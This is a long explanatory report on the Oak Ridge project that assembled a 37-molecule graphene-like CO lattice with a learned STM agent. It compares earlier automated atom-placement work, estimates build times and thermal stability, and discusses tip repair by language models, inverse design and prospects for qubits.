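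Even if the team's assignment is right, the Oak Ridge lattice resembles graphene only in the pattern of its bands. Its hopping strength, estimated from the shoulder, is about 6 percent of graphene's 2.7 eV, so the bands are graphene-like only over a small range of energies, and heat blurs them far more easily than graphene's. The patch is also too small to copy a graphene sheet exactly. Even 54 real carbon atoms in this arrangement, with hydrogen around the edge, form a molecule with an energy gap of well over an electronvolt, while graphene has no gap.

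The lattice has none of graphene's useful properties as a material. Graphene is a strong sheet that people can lift off one surface and place on another, and it conducts electricity and heat at room temperature. The CO molecules in the lattice are not bonded to one another, and a sideways force of 160 piconewtons can move one. The copper supplies the electrons that the lattice arranges, but it also makes the lattice useless as a wire, because nearly all of any current would flow through the copper.

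The phrase "graphene-like properties" would suit the Oak Ridge lattice, provided the minimum at 80 mV is its Dirac point. SLAC claimed no more than that in its 2012 release on the hand-built lattice, although the Stanford group had varied the spacing, opened a gap and imitated a magnetic field.

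## Comparable experiments: who had automated atom and molecule placement before

Narasimha and colleagues write in the introduction to their preprint that fully automated fabrication of artificial lattices with an STM "has not been demonstrated to date". In the next sentence, they call their own work "semi-automated".

The statement is easiest to defend if a fully automated system must repair its own tip as well as place every molecule, and an artificial lattice must be a pattern that researchers built for its effect on electrons and then measured. The team probably meant something like this, because it cites the most obvious counterexamples in the same introduction. By a looser standard, in which a program plans and carries out every move, other groups had built lattices automatically years earlier.

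### Assembly by fixed rules

Celotta, Stroscio and colleagues (2003) at NIST gave a conference talk called *Autonomous Atom Assembly* in November 2003. People then moved atoms by hand or with rudimentary help from a computer. The NIST system, like Oak Ridge's, starts with atoms scattered at random over copper. According to NIST's *Atom Manipulation with the Scanning Tunneling Microscope*, the program images the surface and locates each atom on the copper's atomic grid. It then plans a series of tip moves to bring the atoms to the positions in a diagram, keeping the construction time short and allowing for errors to be corrected. The settings for the moves are fixed in advance, so the system does not have to learn them.

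The program arranged cobalt atoms on Cu(111), the surface Oak Ridge later used, into the institute's logo and an elliptical ring that traps electron waves. Stroscio, Celotta and colleagues (2014) reported in *Autonomous Assembly of Atomically Perfect Nanostructures Using a Scanning Tunneling Microscope* that nobody had to intervene "to place each atom" and that this made construction faster.

The NIST team also built with CO. NIST's February 2015 news release, *Autonomous Atom Assembly of Nanostructures using a Scanning Tunneling Microscope*, describes CO lattices on copper, with vacancies that form quantum dots, small pockets that confine electrons. A missing molecule creates such a pocket in the same way as the gaps in the Oak Ridge lattice do. NIST says the construction was free of human intervention.

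These lattices are the most direct counterexample to the Oak Ridge statement, since they were built from the same molecule on the same metal more than ten years before the preprint. But the release gives neither the number of CO molecules nor the building time, and it mentions electronic measurements only for the cobalt structures. An operator may also have repaired the tip between moves, which would not count as intervening to place an atom.

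A group at Delft University of Technology used the NIST approach on a much larger scale. In *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory*, Kalff, Rebergen and colleagues (2016) covered a copper crystal with a single layer of chlorine and moved the vacancies, the sites missing a chlorine atom. To move a vacancy by one site, the microscope sends a current of about one microampere through a point near a neighbouring chlorine atom. The atom hops into the vacancy and leaves a new one behind. With a good tip, more than 99 percent of the hops went in the intended direction.

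The planning resembled Oak Ridge's. A program found the vacancies in an image and assigned them to targets so as to keep the total distance short. A pathfinding algorithm then chose routes that avoided collisions. If one vacancy blocked another's way to a target, the program sent the blocking vacancy to that target and moved the other to where the blocking vacancy had been. Oak Ridge had no equivalent rule and relied on short total distances to prevent most collisions.

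The memory held 8,128 bits, each stored in the position of one vacancy. The program built it in blocks of 64 bits, taking about ten minutes per block. At that rate, the 127 working blocks would have taken about 21 hours, which is less time than Oak Ridge needed for 37 molecules.

Chlorine makes the work much easier. Its atoms form a visible grid, so the program can find a marker made of vacancies and count sites from there. On bare Cu(111), the Oak Ridge team had to work out the grid from the positions of CO molecules, and an 11 percent error in distance would have spoiled the lattice. The Delft program could also check each move without taking a new image. It moved the tip to the chlorine atom's old and new positions and compared the heights there.

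The group designed the memory to store data, not to change the behaviour of electrons, so it was not an artificial lattice in the strict sense. The same laboratory built artificial lattices a year later. *Emergence of quasiparticle Bloch states in artificial crystals crafted atom-by-atom* (Girovsky, Lado and colleagues, 2017) describes chlorine vacancies arranged in chains and two-dimensional patterns, including an 8 × 8 checkerboard. Each vacancy holds an electron state about 3.4 eV above the Fermi level, and the states of neighbouring vacancies overlap to form bands.

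The group made two of the checks on these bands that the Oak Ridge result lacks. It compared chains of different lengths and found that the bottom of the band stopped moving after three vacancies at the widest spacing and eight at the closest. It also mapped standing waves at many voltages and worked out how their energy depended on wavevector. The waves behaved as if the electrons had 1.47 times their normal mass in the checkerboard and 0.13 times in a striped pattern. The group's calculations gave 0.98 and 0.22, so these masses are only a rough description.

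Girovsky and colleagues call the Delft placement technique "fully automated", but say only that they made their own patterns by atom manipulation. If a program built those patterns, they contradict the Oak Ridge statement even under a strict definition of an artificial lattice, but researchers could also have made patterns of this size by hand. At Aalto University in Finland, Drost, Ojanen and colleagues (2016), in *Topological states in engineered atomic lattices*, used the same kind of vacancies to make a Lieb lattice, a square grid with an extra site in the middle of each side. They measured its electron states too, but described automated building as something that could later be combined with their approach.

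### Assembly by learned moves

Fixed rules work when people already know which settings move an atom. In *Autonomous robotic nanofabrication with reinforcement learning*, Leinen, Esders and colleagues (2020) took on a task for which the right movement was hard to find. They were the first to automate a manipulation at this scale with reinforcement learning. The task was to peel a flat molecule, PTCDA, out of a tightly packed layer on silver, where hydrogen bonds hold it to its neighbours. The tip bonds to an oxygen atom at the molecule's edge and has to pull the molecule free without breaking that bond.

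The tip rises 0.01 nm at each step, and the agent can also shift it 0.03 nm sideways in one of four directions. If the bond breaks, the molecule drops back into the layer and the agent tries again. Even in a simulation, a standard learning algorithm typically needed more than 150 attempts, by which time a real tip might have changed. The group sped up learning by letting the agent practise on a simple model of where the bond had already broken and changing the training so that warnings about those places reached earlier points on the path.

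One of the group's images shows 16 holes that the agent made in the layer by removing molecules. The agent did not build anything with the molecules it removed. An experimenter confirmed each removal and put the molecule down elsewhere on the silver.

A group at Graz University of Technology published experiments in 2023 in which an agent learned to steer a single molecule around a square 10 nm on a side. In *MAM-STM* (2024), Ramsauer, Cartus and Hofmann released free software that moves both atoms and molecules to chosen places. The software first tries a range of voltages and tip heights, and excludes those that would damage the molecule or lift it off the surface. It then learns from each move as if the molecule had been heading for every possible target, so one move provides many training examples. Training takes about half a day.

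The Graz group used the software to arrange silver atoms and phthalocyanine molecules, which are larger than CO, into an infinity sign. A person selects each atom or molecule and its destination on a screen, so the software replaces only the operator's skill in moving them. The Oak Ridge program also decides which molecule goes where.

Researchers have also trained agents to alter molecules. *Precise large-scale chemical transformations on surfaces* (2024) describes a system that learned to remove bromine from hundreds of porphyrin molecules on gold.

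The closest precedent for the Oak Ridge agent is the agent in *Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning*, also from Aalto. It moved silver atoms on a silver crystal at about 5 kelvin. For each move, it chose the voltage, the ratio of current to voltage, and the start and end points of the tip's path. It had up to five moves to bring an atom to a random target no more than 2 nm away, and succeeded if the atom ended up within 0.166 nm of the target. Oak Ridge's limit was 0.3 nm. After about 2,000 of these tasks, or 6,000 moves, the agent succeeded in 100 tasks out of 100, with an average error of 0.089 nm.

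The Aalto agent controlled the end of the tip's path, so it could learn to overshoot. It moved the tip slightly past the target, and further past on longer moves. The Oak Ridge agent cannot change the path, so the team had to program overshooting as a remedy for stuck molecules.

The Aalto group also compared the agent with fixed settings that people had tuned by hand, which Oak Ridge did not do. Under three different tip conditions, the fixed settings succeeded in 100, 92 and 68 percent of the tasks. With further training, the agent reached more than 95 percent in the two worse conditions. Learning did not improve the success rate with a good tip, but it let the agent adapt when the tip changed.

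However, the agent needed a few hundred more tasks to recover fully after a major tip change. At the training average of three moves per task and about a minute per move, 200 tasks would take ten hours. People also still had to reshape the tip after it crashed deeply into the surface.

Oak Ridge compared its agent only with random settings, which performed even worse than their average of ten pushes per episode suggests. Narasimha and colleagues ended each episode when the molecule arrived or after ten pushes. The ten random episodes took 100 pushes in total, so every episode must have run to the limit, with the molecule arriving on the tenth push or not at all.

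For its final experiment, the Aalto group combined the agent with programs that assigned atoms to targets and planned their routes. The system built a kagome lattice of 42 silver atoms in 66 moves, which took about an hour, not counting the time to deposit the atoms. The group calls the combination "fully autonomous". It published the lattice almost three years before the Oak Ridge preprint.

The Aalto lattice is a clear counterexample if "fully automated" refers to planning and moving the atoms. It is a weaker one if an artificial lattice must have the intended effect on electrons, because the group showed an image of the lattice but no spectrum. Some atoms may also have been on the wrong sites. The group estimated that the agent put an atom on the site nearest its target 61 to 93 percent of the time, depending on which sites silver atoms can occupy. Even at 93 percent, about three of the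 42 atoms would be on the wrong sites.

### How fast people and programs build

IBM's 2013 stop-motion film *A Boy and His Atom*, whose figures are made of CO molecules on copper, gives an idea of how fast people can work. Four researchers worked 18-hour days for two weeks to make its 242 frames, or about one frame an hour. The Oak Ridge system averaged 41 minutes per molecule, so the IBM team would have matched it by moving only one or two molecules per frame. The figures contain dozens of molecules, and many frames must have needed more moves than that. Skilled people were therefore probably faster than the Oak Ridge system, but it took four of them working long days, and automation saved that labour.

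| Work | What it moved | What chose the moves | Amount | Time | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM film, 2013 | CO on copper | People | 242 frames | About 250 hours | Everything |
| Stroscio and colleagues | Cobalt atoms and CO on copper | Fixed rules | Logo, rings and lattices | Shorter than by hand | Supplied the design |
| Kalff and colleagues | Chlorine vacancies on copper | Fixed rules | 8,128 bits | About 21 hours | Prepared the chlorine layer |
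| Leinen and colleagues | PTCDA on silver | Learned agent | 16 removals in one image | – | Checked removals, put molecules down |
| *Precise atom manipulation through deep reinforcement learning* | Silver atoms on silver | Learned agent and route planner | 42 atoms | About 1 hour | Reshaped the tip after crashes |
| Ramsauer and colleagues | Atoms and molecules on silver | Learned agent | One infinity sign | Half a day of training | Selected each piece and target |
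| Narasimha and colleagues | CO on copper | Learned agent and programmed remedies | 37 molecules | About 25 hours | Repaired the tip, adjusted settings, restarted the program |

The Aalto system needed 1.6 moves per atom, while the Oak Ridge system needed 24 iterations per molecule. Both took about a minute per move. Part of the gap comes from the materials, because single metal atoms usually slide more easily than CO. On Cu(111), for example, moving a CO molecule takes about nine times as much force as moving a cobalt atom. The Aalto agent also made only short moves and built the lattice in units of eight atoms.

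Training is another likely reason. At a minute each, the Aalto agent's 6,000 training moves would have taken about 100 hours, four times as long as the whole Oak Ridge build. The Oak Ridge team used a small set of recorded moves to save time on the microscope. It may have lost some of that time during the build, when a better-trained agent might have needed fewer pushes. Less training could still be the right choice for a single lattice, but a group that planned to build dozens with similar tips would gain more from a long training run.

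### Repairing the tip without an operator

Tip conditioning was the main job that Oak Ridge left to people. In October 2026, Cheng, Xu and colleagues at Boston College showed in *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* that large language models can condition tips. They connected the models to an STM through software called quailbot. Earlier programs had used image classifiers and control policies trained for the task. The language models relied on general knowledge, lessons from a human expert at the instrument, and a running record of their actions and the results.

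Improving a tip is difficult because the same action can make it better or worse. A model can press the tip gently into the surface or apply a short voltage pulse, but it must take a new image to check the result. In one run, a model applied two identical 5-volt pulses of one millisecond each. The first left the tip with several points at its end, and the second sharpened it.

In two of the runs, the researchers gave the model only a starting prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol restored a deliberately damaged tip in 71 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took 116 minutes to restore a different tip. The researchers had told it that the mechanism that moves the tip over long distances was jammed, and it worked around the jam. A human expert confirmed from the final images that both tips could resolve the atoms of the sample, a crystal of iron telluride. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, received the same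 prompt as Claude and failed.

The larger models also failed at times. The researchers once loaded a bent tip without telling the model, which wrongly reported success. After they rejected the report, it tried every procedure it had and stopped without identifying the bend. A human operator could not fully restore that tip either. In another run, the model spent 222 minutes without finding a clean area of the crystal. A person then turned the sample holder by 120 degrees, which the software could not do, and the model finished in 29 minutes.

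Cheng and colleagues did not build anything with the restored tips. A tip that gives sharp images of iron telluride might still be bad at moving CO across copper. When a molecule repeatedly moved the wrong way, the Oak Ridge operators took it as one sign that the tip had changed. An automatic repair system for Oak Ridge would need to test the tip by moving a spare molecule as well as by taking an image.

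It would also have to protect the unfinished lattice. Claude applied its pulses 216 nm from the area it was imaging, more than 20 times the width of the Oak Ridge lattice, then brought the tip back to the same place. A similar routine could work during a build. At one to two hours each, a few repairs would not add much to a 25-hour job, and nobody would have to be there at night.

No group appears to have combined this kind of tip repair with a system that places molecules. Read strictly, the Oak Ridge statement may therefore still have been true in late 2026, more than a year after the preprint.

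### What Oak Ridge added

One new element was the order of training. Narasimha and colleagues' agent learned first from recorded moves, while the earlier agents they contrast it with learned by trial and error on the microscope. Leinen and colleagues had also pre-trained some of their agents, so preparing an agent in advance was not entirely new. The Oak Ridge team went further by basing the training on a fixed set of real moves, which let it compare saved versions of the agent without using the microscope. It chose the version saved after 10,000 passes through the data, because the critic's errors began to grow beyond that point. The team did not train a second agent entirely on the microscope, so how much time the recorded moves saved is unknown.

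The team also says earlier work did not use the crystal directions along which molecules move most easily. This is true of the Aalto agent, which had to move atoms at any angle because ordinary images did not show the silver lattice. But the Delft program moved vacancies only along the two axes of the chlorine grid, since diagonal moves could not be controlled. Oak Ridge's contribution was to add such moves to a learned agent as a fallback for stuck molecules.

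The more important advance was to build an artificial lattice from scattered molecules with a learned controller and then measure its electrons. Oak Ridge appears to have been the first to do this. That claim is narrower than the preprint's, and it does not depend on how much of the work was automatic. The Aalto group had built a lattice with a learned agent but published no spectrum of it. NIST had built CO lattices without learning, and the Delft group had measured the bands of patterns that it may have built automatically.

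## From 37 molecules to useful materials: speed, cold, tip repair and design

The Oak Ridge system placed 37 molecules in 25 hours, or about 1.5 an hour. In a triangular grid with distance d between neighbours, each molecule takes up an area of (√3/2)d², which is 2.0 nm² at the Oak Ridge spacing of 1.52 nm. One square micrometre, much less than the area of a red blood cell, would therefore hold about 500,000 molecules. At this rate, the system would need 38 years to place them.

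The last column of the table assumes that every molecule reaches its target in one push and that a push and its image take a minute.

| Lattice | Molecules | At the Oak Ridge pace | At one molecule a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Oak Ridge hexagon | 37 | 25 hours | 37 minutes |
| A hexagon twice as wide | 127 | 3.6 days | 2 hours |
| The graphene-like flake planned in 2026 | 306 | 9 days | 5 hours |
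| A lattice of 10,000 molecules | 10,000 | 9 months | 7 days |
| One square micrometre | 500,000 | 38 years | 11 months |
| One square centimetre | 5 × 10¹³ | 4 billion years | 95 million years |

Moving the tip faster would save at most a tenth of the time, because a 5 nm push takes no more than ten seconds of an average 1.7-minute iteration. Needing fewer pushes would save much more. If the system needed 1.6 iterations per molecule instead of 24, matching the Aalto system's figure for silver atoms, building the square micrometre would take two and a half years.

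Scanning fewer lines per image would also save time. In *Generative Image Restoration and Super-Resolution using Physics-Informed Synthetic Data*, Kolev, Rodani and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to fill in the missing lines when the microscope scans only every second or fourth line. The training data were thousands of artificially damaged copies of 36 clean images of hydrogen-covered silicon. Imaging became two to four times faster. If imaging takes up half of each Oak Ridge iteration, the 38 years would fall to between 24 and 29. Shorter scans also give the tip fewer chances to change, so an agent's learned settings should stay useful for longer.

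Such a network may invent features. Kolev and colleagues recommend it for well-understood surfaces, where speed matters more than perfect accuracy. This trade-off suits the images taken between pushes, but a CO molecule on the wrong site is only 0.254 nm out of place, so the finished lattice would still need a complete scan. Some microscopes can already record at video rate, but they need special hardware and a fairly flat surface, and their images are poorer.

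Working in parallel, 38 tips could finish the square micrometre in a year, and 14,000 could finish it in a day. With 14,000 tips, each would have a patch about 8.5 nm square, but the end of a metal tip is usually tens of nanometres across, so the tips would not fit side by side. Parallel tips are better suited to making many small lattices than one large one. Each tip would end in a different arrangement of atoms and would need its own fine-tuned agent and its own repairs. If every tip needed one repair a day, 14,000 tips would need one every six seconds.

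### Why the lattice exists only in the cold

At 9.7 kelvin, the CO molecules have too little thermal energy to hop from one copper atom to the next. Bartels, Wong and colleagues, in *The Impact of CO-CO Interactions on the Diffusive Behavior of CO/Cu(111)*, measured how often single molecules hop between 30 and 40 kelvin. The rate follows the usual formula for crossing a barrier,

rate = ν · e^(−E/kT),

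where T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant, E is the height of the barrier and ν is a constant that sets the overall pace. They found a barrier of 0.075 electronvolts (eV), close to the 0.08 eV that follows from the force needed to move a molecule, and a ν of 53 million per second. The waiting times below come from these two numbers.

| Temperature (kelvin) | Average wait for one molecule to hop | Average wait for the first hop among 37 |
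|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | Far longer than the age of the universe | Far longer than the age of the universe |
| 20 | 5,000 years | 130 years |
| 25 | 9 months | 8 days |
| 30 | 21 hours | 34 minutes |
| 40 | 53 seconds | 1.4 seconds |
| 300 (room temperature) | 0.3 microseconds | 0.01 microseconds |

A lattice of this size could therefore survive a day or more at 25 kelvin but not at 30. The limit is approximate, because the uncertainty of 0.005 eV in the barrier means the rate at 25 kelvin could be about ten times higher or lower. At room temperature the pattern would disappear at once, because each molecule would hop about three million times a second, or tens of billions of times using a textbook value for ν of a trillion per second.

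Neighbouring molecules make hopping somewhat easier. Bartels and colleagues found that a molecule with seven others within eight copper spacings moved about three times as readily as an isolated one. In the Oak Ridge lattice, a molecule away from the edge has six neighbours within that distance. A threefold increase in mobility lowers the safe temperature by only about one kelvin. Zaum, Meyer-auf-der-Heide and Morgenstern (2018), in *Local modification of the surface state properties at dilute coverages*, traced the neighbours' influence to surface electrons, which carry a weak force between molecules. A molecule's mobility rises and falls with the distance to its nearest neighbour.

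An earlier result from Bartels's group doesn't fit the formula. *CO Diffusion on Cu(111)* (Rao, Perry and colleagues, 2004) reported more than one hop a second at 50 kelvin, as expected, but also hops on a time-scale of hours at 17 kelvin, where the formula gives one in ten million years. The microscope tip may have caused the hops at 17 kelvin, or the molecules may have tunnelled through the barrier. If heat caused them, at a rate of one every three hours, extrapolating from the two measurements suggests that a 37-molecule lattice would still last about four months at 9.7 kelvin before its first hop.

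A tip can slide CO over copper because the molecule binds weakly to the surface, but that weak binding also rules out any use outside a refrigerator. Atoms that bind more strongly would stay in place at higher temperatures, but the tip would have to push harder to move them or use a different mechanism. The chlorine vacancies in the Delft memory, for example, stay in place at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

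### Forty thousand defects in forty minutes

Two Oak Ridge researchers took part in a project that rearranged far more atoms, at room temperature. Klein, Roccapriore and colleagues made more than 40,000 defects in a 150 by 100 by 13 nm block of crystal (*Mesoscale atomic engineering in a crystal lattice*, 2026). The work took about 40 minutes, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers ‘reprogram’ materials by quickly rearranging their atoms*.

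Klein and colleagues used a scanning transmission electron microscope, which sends a narrow beam of fast electrons through a thin sample. The sample was chromium sulphur bromide (CrSBr), a magnetic semiconductor made of layers with atom-sized gaps between them. An electron from the beam can knock a chromium atom into a gap, creating a defect that consists of the empty site and the displaced atom. *Defect complexes in CrSBr revealed through electron microscopy and deep learning* (2025) had already reported such defects forming during imaging with a 200-kiloelectronvolt (keV) beam. Klein's team learned to choose where they form and in which direction the atom moves.

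In *Atomic programming of crystalline order into a crystal at the mesoscale*, Klein divides the beam control into three steps. The first, "atomic lock-on", centres the beam on a column of atoms to within 0.02 nm, using very few electrons so that the search does little damage. The second keeps track of the crystal grid as the beam moves from one chosen site to the next. The third, "atom steering", swings the beam rapidly back and forth along a line between columns to push the chromium atoms in the chosen direction.

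The push works because chromium can exchange one set of bonds for another. According to Questaal (2026), the website of a software project that contributed calculations, the atom keeps one of its four bonds to sulphur and replaces the other three with bonds to bromine. The beam excites the crystal's electrons, which briefly lowers the barrier to the atom's movement, and its impact also pushes the atom. At a beam energy of 100 keV, the atoms move too slowly, and damage to the crystal overtakes the controlled motion.

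The beam changes many layers from one position because, after a chromium atom moves in one layer, atoms in the layers above and below shift the opposite way, and the change spreads through the crystal. The beam spent about a second at each location, so it could visit about 2,400 in 40 minutes. That works out to 17 defects per location, close to the number of layers in a crystal 13 nm thick. The method was about 40,000 times as fast as the Oak Ridge tip if every defect is counted, but about 2,400 times as fast if only the locations that people could choose separately are counted. At this pace, a square micrometre would take less than two days.

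However, the beam only displaces atoms that are already in a crystal, and each can go only to a nearby vacant position. It doesn't add atoms or molecules, and it moves whole columns, so it can't lay out a different pattern in each layer. The tip can put a CO molecule on any free copper atom it can reach and later move it somewhere else. CrSBr is also unusually suitable for the beam because of its gaps and the way its chromium bonds, and the researchers are still investigating which other crystals will work.

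A badly aimed beam can also damage the rest of the crystal. In the simulations in *Defects and Structural Evolution in CrSBr* (2026), bromine is the atom that the beam dislodges most easily, and a missing sulphur atom can lower the barrier for chromium to move by up to 1.1 eV. Such damage could therefore make chromium move where nobody intended it to.

The defects survive in air at room temperature because they lie inside the solid. Electron diffraction confirmed that they form a regular pattern. Their electronic effects have so far only been calculated, whereas the Oak Ridge team measured spectra on its lattice, though the interpretation remains uncertain. Ludwig Bartels, who led the CO measurements above, told Physics World's *Electron beams rearrange atoms in a 3D crystal* that the work was "definitely above the scale" of what an STM could do, but he did not expect anyone to make computer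 chips this way.

### Repairing the tip

Longer builds with an STM require more tip repairs. A program that automates this work has to assess the tip's condition and choose the next action.

Researchers have several ways to automate the judgement. Kolev and colleagues describe one earlier system that learned from 6,167 labelled images to recognise several kinds of fault during a scan. Another needed only one reference image, but the surface had to have a distinctive repeating pattern. The Oak Ridge images don't show the copper atoms, but CO molecules could serve the same purpose. A good tip shows each molecule as one round hollow, while a double tip shows it twice. The Oak Ridge program already takes an image after every push, so it could check the tip without extra scans.

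Choosing the repair action is harder because its effect on the tip is unpredictable. One system used reinforcement learning to choose among six fixed actions, far fewer than an operator has, and restored tips four to five times faster than random choice.

The language models that Cheng and colleagues connected to a microscope could choose more freely. A human expert taught them, among other things, how to tell a dirty surface from a bad tip. In the first run without human help, the model chose a slower tip motion than the expert had taught, and pulled the tip back when it detected something sticking up from the surface. The researchers scored the images by how clearly they showed the crystal's atomic pattern. In the successful runs, scores started between 21 and 42 and ended between 80 and 295.

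Both unaided runs with the larger models succeeded, which is encouraging, but two runs are too few to establish reliability. A method that works a quarter of the time would succeed in both runs about once in 16 tries. The failures are also a concern for long builds, because the models could detect a problem without finding its cause. When the motor that moves the tip over long distances jammed and nobody told the model, it guessed that the tip had left the crystal and landed on glue. It ordered 6,000 more steps, even after the researchers had disclosed the jam and raised the motor's voltage. Later analysis showed that the tip had moved only 6.5 nm, though the model still finished the task.

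How often a tip needs repair depends on the task. Leinen and colleagues reported that the end of the tip changed in 20 percent of their molecule-removal experiments, and they left those experiments out of their statistics. Each experiment could include many tries. The Oak Ridge team marked its repairs on a plot of the rewards but gave no count in the text. If a tip needed repair after every ten molecules, and each repair took an hour and a half, repairs would add more than eight years to building the square micrometre and about two days to building a lattice of 306 molecules.

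Repairing the tip also doesn't restore its former shape, so the agent may need different settings afterwards. The retrained Oak Ridge agent chose higher speeds than before with the new tip it used for the large lattice. A fully unattended system would therefore have to repair the tip and then adapt the agent to it.

### A view from Nottingham

A University of Nottingham group with long experience of moving atoms and molecules has a similar view of what is missing. At the end of *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI that controlled the tip and corrected its errors could build atom by atom on microscopic or even macroscopic scales. They connect this to the molecular "nanofactory" that the engineer Eric Drexler proposed more than 30 years ago, a machine that would make products by joining molecules in chosen positions.

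They think anything resembling such manufacturing would need a system that recognises what is in the image and decides what to do next, as well as better ways of pushing atoms. They point out that automated assembly is more than a decade old and that the recent advance is in how a program chooses each move. They expect it to be especially difficult to make the system robust to imperfect tips. One of their examples is a tip that looked mangled in an electron microscope but had moved caesium atoms with atomic precision, because the few atoms at its end happened to be right.

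Alonso Perez and colleagues at Nottingham are trying to give a learning agent more information about each move. They move caesium atoms over indium antimonide with an atomic force microscope, recording the forces on the tip, the energy the vibrating tip loses and the tunnelling current. The Oak Ridge agent receives no direct information about its tip. Force measurements might reveal a change in the tip before a push fails, but the group has not yet reported how much these measurements improve the agent.

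### Choosing what to build

The Oak Ridge team chose a pattern whose properties physicists already knew. Inverse design reverses the forward problem of calculating a given structure's properties. It starts with a property and looks for a structure that has it. Narasimha and colleagues call inverse design "of more interest" than the problem they solved, and propose combining it with their agent.

Inverse design is difficult because there are so many possible patterns. The Oak Ridge hexagon covers 1,027 copper atoms, and there are about 10⁶⁸ ways to choose 37 of them, though many of these differ only by symmetry or put molecules too close together. Nobody can calculate the spectrum of every pattern, so a program has to learn which ones are promising.

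One of the preprint's authors had already worked on inverse design for ordinary crystals. *Electronic Structure Guided Inverse Design Using Generative Models* (Jia, Ganesh and Fung, 2025) presented DOSMatGen, a program that generates a crystal structure from its density of states, which an STM spectrum roughly measures at a surface.

DOSMatGen is a diffusion model, like many image generators. During training, the researchers scrambled known crystals step by step, and a neural network learned to undo the scrambling. To generate a crystal, the program starts with random elements, positions and cell dimensions and repeatedly applies the network's corrections. To steer the result, it calculates each correction twice, once with the target density of states and once without, and combines them as

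(1 + ω) · s(with target) − ω · s(without target).

Here s is the correction and ω sets how strongly the target counts. The team set ω to 1, which amplifies the target's effect by doubling the first correction and subtracting the second.

The team used 60 percent of a data set of 50,790 inorganic crystals for training, then had the program reconstruct about 10,000 others from the number of atoms and the density of states at each atom. A second network estimated the densities of states of the reconstructed crystals. These estimates differed from the targets by 0.120 on average, compared with 0.096 for the real crystals. The program recovered the exact composition in 58.7 percent of cases and a closely matching structure in 14.7 percent. A different crystal with the right electronic structure could be a useful discovery, so the low rate of structural matches isn't necessarily a failure.

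These computer tests gave the program a separate target for every atom, which is more than a designer would normally know. *Integrating electronic structure into generative modeling of inorganic materials* (2025) reports that adding a map of the electrons' charge improves such generators. But *Inverse Materials Design via Joint Generation of Crystal Structures* (2026) still describes crystal generators as "insufficient for practical materials applications".

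Designing a CO lattice is in some ways easier. The copper and the molecules are given, each molecule must stand on a copper atom, and only the pattern is unknown. Many crystals that a generator proposes are impossible to make, whereas an STM could build almost any CO pattern in which the molecules aren't too close together. A search would need a forward model like the calculations by Coger and colleagues, which relate the spacing of the molecules to the electronic structure. However, the simple estimate for the 37-molecule lattice differs from the measured dip by about 0.2 eV. A search using a model with that much error would choose the wrong pattern, so researchers would first need a model that reproduces the measured spectrum of that lattice.

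So far the group has continued with patterns whose properties are known. In their 2026 talk, Yang and colleagues reported kagome lattices as well as graphene-like ones. Besides Dirac points, an ideal kagome lattice has a flat band, in which electrons have the same energy whatever their wavevector. If the electron wave has alternating signs on the six sites around a hexagon, each site just outside touches one positive and one negative site, and the two contributions cancel. The electron can't leave the hexagon, so its energy doesn't depend on its wavevector.

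Flat bands interest physicists because even weak repulsion between electrons in them can determine how the electrons behave. This will be hard to exploit on copper, where escaping electrons blur a CO lattice's energy levels by 0.04 eV, roughly the same as the estimated repulsion of about 0.045 eV in the hand-built graphene lattice. Another group had already made the kagome pattern from CO on the same copper surface in 2019, according to *Two-dimensional Kagome Materials* (2024). Yang and colleagues credit their learning system with "substantial improvements in speed and accuracy", but their abstract gives no figures.

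### What a qubit would need

Narasimha and colleagues also suggest using their method to make topological qubits. A qubit is the basic unit of a quantum computer, and most kinds lose their information easily. A topological qubit would spread its information over states in separate places, such as the two ends of a chain of atoms, so a disturbance at one place could not erase it.

The 37-molecule lattice can't become such a qubit, so the team proposes replacing the CO with magnetic atoms and the copper with a superconductor, such as niobium or a compound of niobium and selenium. In a superconductor, electrons form pairs. Magnetic atoms disturb the pairing, and the right arrangement of them should produce the special states at its ends or edges. The team would also have to retrain its agent for these atoms and surfaces.

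The microscope would also have to be colder. Niobium becomes superconducting only below about 9.3 kelvin, and the team worked at 9.7. Seeing the states clearly would require a much lower temperature, because at 9.7 kelvin heat blurs a spectrum by about 3 millielectronvolts, twice the energy that separates niobium's electron pairs from its first excited states. A magnetic tip would help examine the atoms. One of the tips that a language model restored for Cheng and colleagues turned out to be magnetic, though no one had requested a magnetic tip.

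After placing the atoms, the team would have to rule out ordinary defects, which can produce states at the same energy. It would then have to find a way to write, change and read the information.

### "Programmable resource" and replicators

The laboratory's announcement used the phrase "programmable resource", and some people online spoke of "replicators", the fictional machines that make any object on request. "Programmable" has some basis, because a new list of positions produces a new pattern with a different effect on the electrons. But it applies only to one type of molecule on one metal surface, in a vacuum, below about 25 kelvin.

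Nothing in this experiment justifies calling the system a "replicator". A square centimetre of the lattice would take four billion years to build and contain about two billionths of a gram of CO. The system slides existing molecules across a flat surface without bonding them together, whereas a machine that made objects would have to form strong bonds in three dimensions. Work on that is at a much earlier stage. In their review, Alonso Perez and colleagues describe lowering copper atoms from the tip one at a time to build a three-atom triangle, which they could not make by pushing atoms sideways. They have tentative evidence that adding a fourth atom this way makes a cluster that isn't flat.

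The Oak Ridge approach is much better suited to research, where nobody needs a gram of material. A few dozen molecules are enough to test an idea about electrons, and a few thousand would make a lattice in which most sites are far from an edge. At the present pace, the planned flake of 306 molecules would take nine days, which is tedious for people working in shifts but reasonable for a machine that could repair its own tip. At one molecule a minute, the microscope could make more than thirty lattices of 37 molecules in a day. A group could vary the spacing, add a defect or scramble the pattern as a control, and measure each version instead of drawing conclusions from a single patch.
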